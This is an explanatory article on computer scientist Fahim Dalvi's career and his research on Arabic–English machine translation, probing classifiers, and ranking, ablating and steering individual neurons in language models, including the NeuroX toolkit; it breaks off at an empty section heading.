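# Fahim Dalvi: career and research on how language models work

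## Education, career and research partners

Fahim Dalvi is a software engineer and computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. He started out in machine translation, mostly between Arabic and English, and then began studying what translation systems learn about language. That research led to NeuroX, an open-source toolkit for analysing individual units inside a language model, on which he is the lead author. He also leads pre-training for Fanar, Qatar's national language models, according to the *Fanar* page on his website.

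Nobody designs the inside of a neural network by hand, so anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it without knowing what the numbers mean. Dalvi and his colleagues look for ways to work out what they mean and to check whether the answers are right. *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that Dalvi co-taught, gives some practical reasons for doing this. Researchers who know which units contribute nothing can remove them, so the model needs less computation. They can also try to reduce a model's bias by starting with the units that respond to gender or race.

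Most early research of this kind examined whole layers of a network at once. In a 2020 abstract, Dalvi and three co-authors noted that the field had still paid very little attention to individual neurons. The abstract appears on *Fahim Dalvi*, his page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Hassan Sajjad*, the toolkit has been downloaded more than 20,000 times.

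### The basic ideas

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer, without anyone writing grammar rules into the network.

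When a language model processes a sentence, every layer produces a list of numbers for each word, called the word's *representation* at that layer. The representation depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". In Dalvi's work, a *neuron* is one position in the list. The base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers.

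A *probe* is a small classifier that tests what a representation contains. The researcher runs labelled sentences through a trained network without changing its weights, saves the representations, and trains the probe to predict the label, such as noun or verb, from them. The simplest probes are linear. For each possible label, they multiply each neuron's value by a learned weight and add up the products, then pick the label with the highest total. If the probe does well on sentences it did not train on, the representation probably carries information about parts of speech.

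That result is weaker than it sounds, because a network can carry information it never uses. Sajjad and colleagues note in the tutorial that studies of representations do not connect their findings to the cause of a prediction. To find causes, researchers have to interfere with the network, for instance by setting some neurons to zero (an *ablation*) and measuring how much performance falls.

The first networks Dalvi probed were translation systems. Older, statistical systems learn which source words and phrases correspond to which target ones from a parallel corpus, a large set of sentences paired with their translations. *Neural machine translation* uses the same sort of data but trains one network from end to end. An encoder turns the source sentence into representations, and a decoder uses them to produce the translation piece by piece. These systems are good for studying learned grammar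 because, as Dalvi writes in his 2017 course notes, *Deep Learning for Machine Translation*, they learn morphology (the structure of words) and syntax although the training data doesn't explicitly include either.

Researchers usually grade the translations with BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with a human translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the share of the system's sequences that also occur in the human version; call these shares p₁ to p₄. The score is

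BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with r the length of the human translation and c the length of the output. Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and speak of "BLEU points". The score is cheap and repeatable, but it rewards shared wording, so a good translation in different words can score badly.

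### Education and posts

Dalvi studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, the American university's campus in Doha, from August 2010 to May 2014. He then took a master's in computer science at Stanford from September 2014 to May 2016. These dates come from the research portal of Hamad Bin Khalifa University. The university's staff page, *Mr. Fahim Dalvi*, instead places the bachelor's degree in Pittsburgh, where Carnegie Mellon has its main campus. Doha is almost certainly right, because the same page lists two Carnegie Mellon student awards from 2014, both in Doha, and Dalvi introduces himself as a freshman at Carnegie Mellon Qatar in a note from about 2011 on his own site.

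His interests in that note were Linux systems, programming and multi-touch technology. In 2012, while an undergraduate, he worked as a 3D content creator for the Formula One team Williams. He co-founded Problemia in 2015, while at Stanford, and stayed with it until 2016. By then he had found that he liked machine learning research as much as engineering, and decided to do both. He has since published little on reinforcement learning or evolutionary algorithms, two of the subjects that interested him then.

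He joined QCRI in 2016 as a research associate on the machine translation team of the institute's Arabic Language Technologies group, according to *Fahim Dalvi*, a speaker biography from the World Innovation Summit for Education (WISE). He became a software engineer at QCRI in 2017. Sources differ on his current title. Hamad Bin Khalifa University's staff page lists him as "Software Engineer", while *What is NeuroX?*, QCRI's website for the project, lists him as "Senior Software Engineer". The most likely explanation is that he was promoted and the staff page was not updated, since its newest papers date from 2019 and the NeuroX site lists work from 2025. Neither site gives a date for a promotion.

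Dalvi's title is software engineer, which is unusual for someone with so many research papers. He divides his work at QCRI among research on large language models, the heavy engineering needed to build them, and ordinary software engineering that makes the group's research easier for other people to use. He also teaches deep learning, mentors at local hackathons and advises early-stage start-ups. His publications reflect this engineering work. Of his seven first-author papers in the ACL Anthology, four are system demonstrations, a category for working software. They present a live speech translator, the NeuroX library, a web tool for browsing a model's concepts, and a framework for benchmarking language models.

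The awards on Dalvi's staff page date from 2014 to 2017. Two are from Carnegie Mellon, one for academic achievement and one for student leadership. He also received the HBKU President's Award in 2014, a prize at a Stanford hackathon in 2015, and a prize for audience experience at the BBC's NewsHack in London in 2017. The 2016 award for the best Arabic system at the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation, an annual competition, went to a team. The paper on that system has four authors, with Nadir Durrani first and Dalvi second, and Durrani's staff page also lists the prize.

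### Teaching

In September 2017 Dalvi and his QCRI colleague Hassan Sajjad taught a course on deep learning for machine translation at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, during the German linguistics society's fall school. The course lasted 15 hours, according to Sajjad's *Teaching*. The students, who had little background in machine learning, built a first model, worked through word embeddings and neural language models to a complete translation system, and finished by examining what such a system learns about morphology and syntax. The group's first papers on that last topic came out the same year. Dalvi and Sajjad also taught a broader lecture series, which Sajjad describes in *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing*, with exercises in the Python framework Keras after every lecture.

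The 2021 tutorial had a more expert audience, at the North American meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Dalvi taught it with Sajjad, Durrani and Narine Kokhlikyan, a research scientist at Facebook AI. The programme ran to just over three hours and gave half of that to neurons. Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods for studying neurons into four groups:

- visualisation, in which a person looks at when a neuron is active;
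- corpus selection, which collects the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly;
- neuron probing, which uses a trained probe to find the neurons that best predict a property;
- unsupervised methods, which need no labels at all.

Another hour covered causation analysis, which estimates how much each input word or neuron contributed to a particular prediction. Only the last ten minutes covered combining the two approaches, so that an explanation of a prediction could refer to concepts a person would recognise. That was still mostly a plan in 2021, and Dalvi and his colleagues spent much of the following years working on it.

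### Research partners

Dalvi usually publishes with people he has worked with before. The NeuroX site lists 32 papers from 2017 to 2025, and he is an author of 31. The table shows how many of those 31 he wrote with each of six partners.

| Partner | Papers shared with Dalvi | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Nadir Durrani | 31 | 2017–2025 |
| Hassan Sajjad | 26 | 2017–2024 |
| Yonatan Belinkov | 11 | 2017–2020 |
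| James Glass | 7 | 2017–2020 |
| Anthony Bau | 3 | 2019 |
| Preslav Nakov | 2 | 2019, 2023 |

So Durrani is on every one. Dalvi's Anthology page, which also covers translation, speech and Arabic benchmarks, lists 36 papers, with Durrani on 35 and Sajjad on 27. So much shared authorship makes it hard to say which ideas are Dalvi's own. Author order gives some guidance, since the first author in this field has usually done the largest share of the work. Dalvi is first author on seven of the 31 NeuroX papers, more than anyone else, and Durrani and Sajjad are first on five each. The other 14 have other first authors, often students or junior colleagues.

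Durrani is still at QCRI. According to Hamad Bin Khalifa University's profile, *Dr. Nadir Durrani*, he received his doctorate at Stuttgart in 2012, did postdoctoral work at Edinburgh, joined the institute as a scientist in 2015 and has been a senior scientist since 2021. Before he turned to neural networks, he worked on statistical translation, especially word order.

Sajjad, who also has a Stuttgart doctorate, was a senior research scientist at QCRI when the three taught the 2021 tutorial. He then left for Canada, where Dalhousie University (2023) introduced him as a new associate professor in January 2023. He is now a full professor there and a visiting associate professor at NYU Abu Dhabi. The NeuroX site still lists him in its core team of four, with Dalvi, Durrani and the research assistant Basel Mousi. But he and Dalvi have collaborated less closely since the move, and five of Dalvi's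 31 papers, all from December 2023 or later, lack Sajjad's name.

The other early centre of the work was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Belinkov was a doctoral student there when he and the QCRI group published their first studies of translation models in 2017. He finished in 2018, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and is now an associate professor at the Technion in Israel, according to the Israel Young Academy. He was first author on three of the eleven papers he shares with Dalvi, including the earliest ones, so he contributed at least as much to the probing of translation models as anyone in Doha. Glass, a senior research scientist at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, is the last-named author, the usual place for a senior researcher, on all seven papers he shares with Dalvi. Bau, then an MIT undergraduate, was first author of a 2019 paper on finding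 and controlling important neurons in translation models, which the group published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. The NeuroX site lists all three as past collaborators, with the posts they held at the time.

Dalvi and Nakov have written at least four papers together. Two are on the NeuroX list, and *Fahim Dalvi*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists two more from 2021. Both of the 2021 papers are about misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Durrani and Sajjad are co-authors on both. The larger one has 17 authors and came with a dataset of 16,000 tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch and English. Human annotators labelled each tweet for questions such as whether it contained a factual claim, whether the claim was worth checking and how much harm it could do. This work is much closer to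 Nakov's own research than to the study of neurons. He led Tanbih, a project with MIT on propaganda and media bias, as a principal scientist at QCRI, according to the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences' *Prof Preslav Nakov*. He has since moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, where he is professor and department chair, according to its *Natural Language Processing Research Department*. There he helped to develop Jais, an Arabic-centred language model of the same general kind as Fanar.

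## Building translation systems and testing what they learn

Dalvi joined QCRI's machine translation team when it was switching from statistical methods to neural networks. The team built both kinds of system for its prize-winning entry to the 2016 International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). Over the next three years, he and his colleagues built systems that translated live speech and began testing what the trained networks had learned about grammar.

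### The 2016 competition system

The main IWSLT task was to translate TED talks between Arabic and English. In *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16*, Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues (2017) compared a neural system with a strong phrase-based one. Phrase-based systems, the usual kind of statistical translator, use separate components to choose phrases, put them in order and keep the output fluent.

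The main difficulty was that the team had only 240,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, compared with 18.5 million from United Nations documents and 40 million from film and television subtitles. Adding all the UN text to the phrase-based system made it worse, so the team kept only the 3.75% of it that most resembled the talks, plus half the subtitles.

The neural system could use all the training data, as long as the data came in the right order. After training on UN text alone, it averaged 17.5 BLEU on four sets of test talks, well below the 24.5 of a network trained only on TED talks. Further training on subtitles raised the score to 30.8, and a final round on TED talks raised it to 33.7. Combining the predictions of eight versions of the network gave 34.6. The phrase-based system scored 32.6, so almost half of the neural system's two-point lead came from combining networks. From English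 into Arabic, where the team had no such combination, the neural system led by only 18.5 to 18.1. On the official 2016 test talks, the team's main entry scored 31.8 into English and 18.4 into Arabic.

### Live speech

*QCRI Live Speech Translation System* (Dalvi, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a web tool for lectures that uses a single-network version of this translator. The speaker's browser sends audio to a speech recogniser, which returns Arabic text. The tool passes the text to the translator and shows both languages to anyone watching. The team trained the recogniser on 1,200 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts, and it had a word error rate of 23%. A slower model reduced this to 19.3%.

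The team faced the same choice with the translator. The neural system scored 33.6 BLEU and translated 9.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on an ordinary processor. A slimmed-down phrase-based system translated 24 tokens a second but scored only 28.6. The team made the neural system the default and let users switch. With the neural system, the pipeline took about 1.26 seconds to process each second of speech, so it would slowly fall behind a speaker who never paused.

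### Splitting Arabic words

A single written word in Arabic often translates to several words in English. In *Challenging Language-Dependent Segmentation for Arabic*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2017) give the example *wktAbnA* (in Latin transliteration), which means "and our book" and consists of *w* ("and"), *ktAb* ("book") and *nA* ("our").

A translator that works with whole words needs one vocabulary entry for *wktAbnA*, another for "our book", another for "and a book", and so on. Each of these forms is rarer than "book", and the systems in this study had room for only 50,000 entries. If *wktAbnA* isn't among them, the system has no translation for it, even if *ktAb* appeared thousands of times in its training data. Once the word is split into three pieces, the system can reuse what it has learned about each.

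Specialised tools can make these splits, but they are awkward to use and do much worse on Arabic dialects than on standard Arabic. Sajjad and colleagues therefore tried methods that need no knowledge of Arabic. One was *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. Another fed the network one character at a time. A third kept whole words but used a small extra network to compute each word's representation from its characters.

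| Treatment of Arabic words | BLEU, Arabic to English | BLEU, English to Arabic | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 26.3 | 16.6 | 90.9 |
| Specialised Arabic tool | 30.9 | 18.2 | 96.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 31.1 | 18.0 | 94.9 |
| Single characters | 30.2 | 16.4 | 95.9 |
| Whole words built from characters | 30.3 | 13.3 | 95.8 |

For translation, BPE did about as well as the specialised tool in both directions. But it splits words by frequency rather than meaning, which causes problems. It split "driven" into "driv" and "en" but left "driving" whole, which hides the connection between the two words. It also split one unfamiliar Arabic word into familiar pieces that the system then translated as "courage".

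### Translating before the sentence ends

The live tool could keep replacing a partial translation as more words arrived. *Incremental Decoding and Training Methods for Simultaneous Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) addresses a stricter version of the problem, in which the system can't change a word after outputting it. Translating sooner reduces the listener's delay but raises the risk of a wrong guess.

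They measured the delay by *average proportion* (AP). For a source sentence of *m* words and a translation of *n* words,

AP = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / (m × n)

where sᵢ is the number of source words the system has read when it commits to the i-th word of the translation. Suppose both sentences have four words. A system that waits for the end has an AP of (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/16 = 1. One that reads two words and then alternates between writing one and reading one has an AP of (2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/16, or about 0.81.

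Their method follows a fixed schedule. It first reads a few words as a buffer, then alternates between writing and reading a set number of words. Both numbers are chosen to keep the delay within a limit. The decoder keeps its memory of what it has already written, so it doesn't lose context as it would if it translated each chunk separately.

Cho and Esipova (2016), in *Can neural machine translation do simultaneous translation?*, had proposed two adaptive rules. Under the first, the system commits to a word if its probability doesn't fall after the system reads one more source word. Under the second, it commits if the word itself doesn't change. In the QCRI team's own implementation, these rules averaged 25.9 and 17.6 BLEU on Arabic talks, compared with 27.4 for the fixed schedule.

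The next table shows how much the fixed schedule lowered scores compared with waiting for the whole sentence. The scores are averages over the test sets for translation into English. The small models were trained only on TED talks, while the large ones were also trained on other text. The large models also started with a buffer of seven or eight words, compared with four to six for the small ones.

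| Source language | Small model, full sentence | BLEU lost | Large model, full sentence | BLEU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 28.0 | 0.5 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| Czech | 24.0 | 0.3 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 29.7 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 0.7 |
| German | 29.0 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 4.5 |

Losses were largest for German because its main verb often comes at the end of the clause, and an English translation needs it much earlier. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the losses grew with the larger models because the extra text gave words more possible meanings, so the system needed more context to choose between them. The method worked well for three of the languages, but for German it lost most of the improvement from the extra data.

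### Probing a frozen translator

BLEU scores measure how well a system translates but give little information about what it has learned. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), with Dalvi as third author, looked for information about word structure inside the network. They trained translators on TED talks, mainly from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and one from Arabic into Hebrew. They then froze each translator, saved its representation of every word (500 numbers in a typical layer) and trained a probe to predict the word's grammatical tag from that representation.

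The probe identified Arabic parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy when the translator read whole words and 95.4% when it built words from characters. A dedicated Arabic tagger scores about 95%. The test's labels came from automatic taggers. On text labelled by hand, the gap between the two translators was wider, at 80.3% and 93.7%. Building words from characters helped most with words the translator had never seen in training, raising accuracy on them by 37.6 percentage points in the Arabic–Hebrew system.

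The team also compared layers. Layer 0 is the word's representation before the network has looked at the rest of the sentence. These are part-of-speech accuracies for the whole-word systems:

| Source language | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| French | 92.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Czech | 76.3% | 77.0% | 75.7% |

Layer 1 was best each time, though sometimes by very little. Adding a second layer still improved translation, by 1.1 BLEU points in the whole-word Arabic–Hebrew system. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers deal more with word structure and higher ones with meaning.

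They tested this further in a journal article, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), using translation models with four layers. Layer 1 was again best for word structure. Layer 4 was usually best for identifying the grammatical relation between two words, such as verb and object, and it helped most when the words were far apart. Higher layers were also better for most categories of meaning. Modality was an exception in the companion study *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), possibly because the words that express it, such as "must" and "not", are few and mostly unambiguous.

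The Arabic representations were better for predicting grammar when the system translated into English than when it translated into Hebrew. This was counterintuitive because Hebrew has rich word structure much like Arabic's, so translating into it might seem to require closer attention to Arabic word forms. The most likely reason is that the English system was a better translator. This finding is less secure than the one about layers, since Bisazza and Tump got contrasting results in 2018 in a similar experiment with finer-grained tags.

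### A missing skill in the decoder

The original version of the 2017 morphology paper also reported that the decoder captured far less information about word structure than the encoder. Dalvi led the follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2017). The team trained probes to predict full morphological tags, which can include case, number and gender. Probes trained on the encoder were right for 89.5% of German words and 77.0% of Czech words, compared with 44.6% and 36.4% for probes trained on the decoder.

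The team's explanation was that the decoder uses information from the encoder through *attention*, a weighted average of the encoder's representations that favours the source words most relevant to the next word. When they trained a German system without attention, the probe's accuracy on the decoder's representations rose to 50.3%, possibly because the decoder had to learn more itself. When they kept attention and also gave the probe the encoder's representation of the most relevant source word, accuracy rose to 60.3%.

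They then tried to teach the decoder morphology directly. The most successful method gave the network two outputs, one for the next word and one for its tag, and trained them together to maximise

(1 − λ) log P(translation | source) + λ log P(tags | source)

summed over the training sentences. The weight λ sets how much the tags count, and 0.2 worked best. A simpler method, which mixed ordinary translation examples with examples whose output was a sequence of tags, did nearly as well for English to German. A third, which added all the tags to the end of the translated sentence, made translation worse. The successful methods improved BLEU by 0.2 to 0.6 points, with the largest gain from English to German, and improved tagging by up to 3%.

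The gap between encoder and decoder that prompted this work may not be real. In new results from the revised morphology paper, the decoder scored 86.7% on Arabic parts of speech, close to the encoder's 89.6%, and 71.9% for Czech, compared with the encoder's 75.7%. The 2019 journal article found no consistent difference between the two, and the decoder did better in several cases.

One possible cause is a mistake in matching words to representations. After reading a word, the decoder computes a representation that it uses to predict the *next* word, so a representation can easily be paired with the wrong tag. When Belinkov and colleagues deliberately tested Czech representations against the next word's tag, accuracy was 36.3%, almost exactly the figure in Dalvi's study. His team had considered a mismatch and tried moving the tags by one word, but accuracy dropped by almost 15%. That would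 also happen if the tags were already one word off. The similarity between the two figures suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one. The BLEU gains hold either way, because they come from comparing whole translation systems with and without the extra training.

### What a probe can establish

The main objection to all these experiments is that a probe is also trained, so it might learn the tagging task from its own examples. For instance, it could memorise the usual tag for each word and use the representation for little more than identifying the word.

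The 2019 journal article includes several controls for this. Belinkov and colleagues used a linear probe, which can do little computation of its own, and compared it with a rule that gives every word its most frequent tag. For German parts of speech, the probe scored 94.0% and the rule 88.4%. For full French morphology, the scores were closer, at 88.2% and 84.7%, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned. The result was much clearer for English grammatical relations, where the probe scored 93.4% and the equivalent rule 67.1%.

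They also probed untrained networks with random weights. One layer of such a network helped the probe a little, since even random arithmetic mixes in some information from neighbouring words, but performance fell sharply in the layers above, whereas it kept rising in the trained translators. They then trained networks of the same design to copy English sentences instead of translating them. The copying was nearly perfect, but the probe reached only about 80% on grammatical relations from layer 4, against 88% for translators. These controls make it hard to argue that the probe's accuracy came entirely from its own training, at least for grammatical relations.

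But the controls can't show that the translator *uses* any of this information. Testing that requires changing the representation, as Dalvi and his colleagues later did in experiments on individual neurons.

### Words, subwords and characters

The probes could still help people decide which units a network should read if they want to reuse its representations for other tasks. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019), Durrani, Dalvi, Preslav Nakov and colleagues compared whole words, BPE units, single characters and the output of Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful word parts without labelled data. Morfessor splits "shooting" into "shoot" and "ing", while BPE splits it into "sho" and "oting".

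A word split into several pieces has several representations, so the team needed a way to get one for the whole word. Using the last piece's representation worked better than averaging them all. When the pieces were characters, for example, it scored 88.3% on Czech morphology, compared with 84.9% for averaging.

Characters were best for morphology in every language pair, by up to 14 percentage points over whole words. The advantage was largest for rare words and only 1.2 points for English, which has few word endings. Characters were also the most robust to the spelling mistakes the team added, both real ones and artificial ones such as swapped neighbouring letters.

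Character models weren't always best for translation. They scored higher than BPE models when translating into English from Czech (29.0 BLEU to 28.4), but lower from German (34.9 to 35.6) and Russian (21.3 to 22.4). Subwords were also slightly better for syntax, where the network often has to connect distant words. Depth may explain part of this gap, because a network that starts from characters must first assemble them into words. When Belinkov and colleagues added a third layer to the character models in the journal article, the models matched Morfessor on grammatical relations for Czech to English, but not for the other language pair tested.

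## Finding and testing individual neurons

Probing whole representations had shown that translation systems carry information about grammar, but not which neurons carried it or whether the systems used it. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) took up both questions in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which they presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2019. The paper lists Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad as equal contributors. It offers two ways to rank neurons, one for a property the researcher chooses, such as being a noun, and one for the network's own task.

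### Ranking neurons with a probe

*Linguistic Correlation Analysis* starts from a linear probe. Let z be a word's representation and θₗ the probe's weights for label l, one weight per neuron. The probe gives the label the probability

P(l | z) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · z)

where θₗ · z is the weighted sum of the neurons' values and k runs over all the labels. Training looks for the weights that minimise

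−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The other two penalise large weights. The λ₁ penalty (L1) pushes many weights to zero, so the probe relies mostly on a few neurons, but when several neurons carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. The λ₂ penalty (L2) spreads the weight among them. The team used both, setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered the English part-of-speech probe's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

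To turn the weights into a ranking, the method sorts the neurons for each label by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. It takes neurons from the top until they hold a set share of that label's total weight, then raises the share step by step and adds whichever neurons are new. Here is an invented example with four neurons:

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
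| Noun | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Verb | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

At a share of 50%, neuron 1 is enough for nouns and neuron 3 is enough for verbs, so these two rank first. At 80%, nouns also need neuron 2 (0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90) and verbs also need neuron 4 (0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85), so these two rank next.

### Ranking neurons by comparing networks

The second method, *Cross-model Correlation Analysis*, needs no labels. It rests on the assumption that networks trained separately for the same task will all develop neurons for whatever matters most to it. The researcher trains several networks on different data, runs the same text through them and records every neuron's value (its *activation*) at each word. The score of neuron j in network i is

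score(i, j) = max ρ(neuron j of network i, neuron j′ of network i′)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation and the maximum covers every neuron j′ in every other network i′. A neuron scores high if some neuron in another network rises and falls with it.

### What the tests found

The team tried both methods on translation models (English to French, French to English and German to English) and on language models, which predict the next word. The English and French data consisted of 2 million sentences from the United Nations. For each language pair, the team split the data into three parts and trained a separate network on each part. Each translation model's encoder had 2,000 neurons.

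A probe's weights mean little if the probe itself is poor, so the team first compared its accuracy with that of the most-frequent-tag rule:

| Property | Frequent-tag rule (%) | Probe on translator (%) | Probe on language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
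| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |

Most of the margins are small, and two of the French probes did worse than the rule. The paper's text mentions only one of these two, the part-of-speech probe on the language model. The French rankings therefore have weaker support than the English and German ones.

Next came ablation. The team kept only the top or bottom part of a ranking, set all the other neurons to zero and measured the probe's accuracy again. They also trained new probes on the selected neurons alone. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translator:

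| Neurons kept | Original probe, top (%) | Original probe, bottom (%) | New probe, top (%) | New probe, bottom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

Much of the large gap for the original probe results from the ranking itself, since the bottom neurons are the ones that probe gave the smallest weights. The new probes are a fairer test, and their gap is much smaller. Information about parts of speech is spread across the network, with more of it in the top neurons.

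In the more important test, the team removed neurons from the translator itself by setting them to zero. Removing the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. When the team instead removed neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking, the score fell less than it did for the top cross-model neurons but more than for the bottom ones. So the translator depends on neurons that the probe linked to grammar, though less than on some others. This doesn't prove that it uses their grammatical information, because setting a neuron to zero removes all the information the neuron carries.

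Some properties were concentrated in far fewer neurons than others. A couple of neurons held a quarter of the probe's weight for names of months, while the same share for nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen. The ten words that most activated one "month" neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential". Another neuron had strongly positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense ones.

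### Changing a translation through its neurons

If a neuron with opposite values for present and past controls tense, changing its value should change the tense of the translation. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, including Dalvi as fifth author, tested this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They were motivated partly by gender bias in translation. Google Translate, for example, turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "she is a nurse", although Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she".

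The team looked for the encoder neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then ran the encoder as usual, but before the decoder started they replaced those neurons' values at the word they wanted to change with

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average value for the current property (say, past tense), μ₂ is its average for the desired one (present tense), and β sets the size of the change. With β = −1, the new value is exactly μ₂. These are the best results for English to Spanish:

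| Change | Neurons altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing tense by altering a single neuron lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. In a quarter of the past-tense cases, the translated word lost its tense. Altering more neurons didn't help change gender or number, and Bau and colleagues suggest that the network spreads these properties across more neurons.

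The success rate counts only grammatical form, so it can overstate how well the method works. When the team tried to make the translation of "the interested parties" singular, a moderate change in activation gave the correct "La parte interesada". A larger one gave "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense. Even so, these experiments provide better evidence of cause than ablation does, because the team predicted how the translation would change and it often changed that way.

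### The NeuroX toolkit

The group released its methods as software so that other researchers could repeat such experiments. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, a graphical tool. A user loaded a trained model, chose a ranking method and clicked on a neuron to see its activation on each word of a text. The user could then set the neuron to zero or another value and see how the translation and its score changed.

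Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, replaced this with a Python library. According to them, the old version worked with only one translation package and had one ranking method, although the earlier paper lists three methods. The new version works with any model in Hugging Face's widely used transformers library. An analysis takes four steps:

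1. **Extraction.** The library runs text through the model and saves each neuron's activations, with one value per word even if the model splits the word into pieces.
2. **Labelling.** If no labelled data exists, the user can write a rule, for example one that marks every word ending in "ing".
3. **Ranking.** The user picks a method. Several are probes, and three need no training.
4. **Checking.** The library can ablate neurons, test whether a probe has merely memorised its examples, and display the words that activate a neuron most.

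The last step often produces imperfect matches. For one neuron linked to "-ing" verbs in the language model RoBERTa, the top five words were "exciting", "turning", "seeing", "owning" and "bonuses".

### Redundant neurons and layers

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) also used these methods to find out how much of a network a task needs. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, they studied BERT and XLNet, a language model of similar size. Each has 9,984 neurons, including the input layer. The team recorded every neuron's activations on about 44,000 words, grouped the strongly correlated neurons, and kept one at random from each group. Classifiers trained on the remaining neurons did as well on average as those trained on all of them, even after the team removed 85% of BERT's neurons or 92% of XLNet's.

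They then used Linguistic Correlation Analysis to find the smallest set of neurons that kept 97% of full performance on a given task. BERT needed 290 neurons for identifying parts of speech, 30 for judging the sentiment of a sentence and 10 for recognising duplicate questions. For the last two tasks, the team had first trained BERT further on the task itself, which probably gathered the useful information into fewer neurons.

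The team removed neurons from the classifier's input, but BERT still had to compute them, so these figures don't mean that anyone could delete 85% of BERT. Most of the speedup came from stopping the model at a lower layer. That made BERT 2.8 times faster and XLNet 6.2 times faster on tasks that label each word, but only 1.1 and 1.6 times faster on sentence tasks.

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, did shrink the models themselves. With Durrani and Nakov, they removed whole layers and then trained what was left on seven language-understanding tasks. Removing layers from the top worked best overall. The table shows the average points lost, with a minus sign for a gain:

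| Top layers removed (of 12) | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 0.89 | 1.81 |

Removing six layers cut BERT from 110 million parameters to 66 million and halved its running time. The smaller model scored about as well as DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT. Removing the bottom layers hurt performance the most, which fits the earlier evidence that higher layers build on word-level information from lower ones.

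### Do the rankings reflect the neurons or the probe?

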